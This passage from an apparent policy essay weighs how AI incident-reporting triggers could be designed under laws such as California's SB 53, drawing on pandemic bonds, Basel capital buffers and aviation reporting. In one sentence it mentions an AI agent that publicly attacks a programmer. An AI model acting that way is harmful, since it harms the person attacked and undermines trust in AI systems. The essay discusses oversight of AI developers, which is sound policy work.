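At the first calculation after the twelve weeks, cases weren't growing fast enough, probably because the fall in China offset increases elsewhere. The scheme eventually paid about $196 million to 64 countries. The World Bank had announced up to $12 billion of ordinary support on March 3, four weeks before the bonds' conditions were met, because its officials could act on their own judgement.

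The bonds had paid nothing during an earlier Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because a payout required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Pandemic bonds* (2019) that money does most good early in an outbreak, before many people have died.

The conditions were there because investors wouldn't have bought the bonds, or would have demanded a much higher return, if officials could take their money whenever they felt worried. But the designers chose conditions that were easy to verify, which meant waiting until many people had died. SB 53 has the same weakness. Death and bodily injury are clear triggers because they are easier to establish than danger, but they come late.

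### An indicator that officials can overrule

Bank regulators have tried to combine a formula with judgement. The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced in 2010, makes banks build up extra capital during a credit boom so that they can absorb losses when it ends. The formula starts with the credit gap (how far lending is above its trend, as a share of GDP). If the gap is between 2 and 10 percentage points, the suggested buffer is

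buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The suggested buffer is zero for a gap below 2 points, 1.25% for a gap of 6 points, and 2.5% for any gap above 10 points.

National officials must publish this figure but can choose a different one if they explain why. They need that freedom because later revisions to the gap can be large. Britain's gap was negative in the late 2010s, so the formula suggested no buffer, but the Bank of England's officials set one of 1%. In March 2020 they cut it to zero with immediate effect, which freed banks to keep lending as the pandemic began.

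Discretion worked less well in the United States. The Federal Reserve never raised its buffer above zero before the pandemic, so it had nothing to release. Officials who raise a buffer annoy banks immediately and may never be able to prove they prevented a crisis. An AI regulator deciding whether to pause a popular model would face much the same pressure.

### Fixed rules or expert judgement

The best argument for a fixed rule is that people settle it before they know whom it will hurt, so companies can't lobby against it and nervous officials can't delay it when it applies. The EU's legislators recently preferred a fixed rule for a similar reason. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted the high-risk rules to begin only after it had confirmed that technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states chose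 fixed dates to make the timing certain.

The best argument for judgement is that nobody can list every dangerous event in advance. A rule written in 2020 would probably not have mentioned an AI agent that publicly attacks a programmer. Experts can also see when a formula gives a silly answer, as the Bank of England's officials did.

The right mixture depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose that acting costs *C*, and that it would prevent a loss of *L* if the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of real danger is greater than

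*C* / *L*

Reports and pauses need different incident definitions because they are justified at different probabilities. If a report costs a company $20,000 to write and might prevent a $100 million loss, the company should report whenever the probability of preventing the loss is above one in 5,000. If a pause costs $500 million and might prevent a $10 billion loss, that probability should be above one in 20.

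Simple conditions should therefore automatically trigger easy actions such as reporting, saving logs and starting a review, even if most alarms are false. The Sahm rule would be a reasonable template for these triggers. For a disruptive action such as withdrawing an AI model, officials could follow the Basel approach, in which they would use a published indicator as a guide and have to explain publicly any departure from it. This would make it harder for officials to hide a failure to act, though they could still make bad decisions.

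### Who decides that the condition is met

Companies have the strongest claim to make the first judgement because they have the evidence. An outside inspector would take days to find logs that a company engineer can open in a minute. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are almost the only people who can see warnings of most kinds of AI incident, but they also have the least reason to report them.

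Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, makes the opposite case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so California has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. The law's special protections for whistleblowers cover only employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers such an incident while doing other work may have to rely on more general laws for protection.

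The penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they don't. New York can fine large developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Having several sources of reports makes it harder for any one of them to hide an incident. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other animals reached the American aviation regulator's database. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The regulator also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation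 workers.

One company may dismiss an odd failure as a bug, but an independent body that receives the same report from three companies can recognise a pattern. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports directly from the providers it supervises, including those whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models.

A good division of labour would have companies report simple facts and the independent office decide how to label them. A company can establish that an outsider copied its model's weights, and an auditor can check this. Whether the theft materially increases the risk of a catastrophe is a judgement, and the company is badly placed to make it fairly. The office would need its own technical staff, because otherwise it would rely on the company to interpret the facts.

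### Staying below the line

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that unusually many had 49. A regulator could look for a similar cluster in AI reports, such as a suspicious number of failures that affect 9.9% of customers when the threshold is 10%. This works only if there are plenty of incidents, and hopefully there will never be enough to test a threshold of 50 casualties.

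Developers could also train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, although SB 53 makes this harder by including later rounds of training in the total. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and consider whether outsiders can verify them. The law doesn't require the same review of the definition of a critical safety incident.

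A gradual scale weakens the incentive to understate. Under the Basel formula, a country that understates its credit gap by 0.1 points reduces the suggested buffer by only about 0.03 percentage points. If the full 2.5% buffer applied only above a single cut-off, the same understatement could remove all of it. An AI law could similarly require a brief report for a small incident, a full investigation for a larger one and an outside inquiry for the worst.

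A company can also avoid a duty by not looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer to report. A duty to monitor would reduce this problem, especially if inspectors sometimes planted test incidents to see whether the company noticed them.

Sometimes people fear the label itself. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, American banks worried that borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending window would make them look weak. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* that banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to borrow elsewhere, and 1.26 points more after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

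An AI company might go to similar trouble to avoid reporting a "critical safety incident". California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws, and according to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections should make honest reporting more likely, but the public records exemptions also stop outsiders from checking whether a company reported an incident. California must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If California's first total is zero, the public won't be able to tell whether there were no serious events, the definition excluded them or companies didn't report them.
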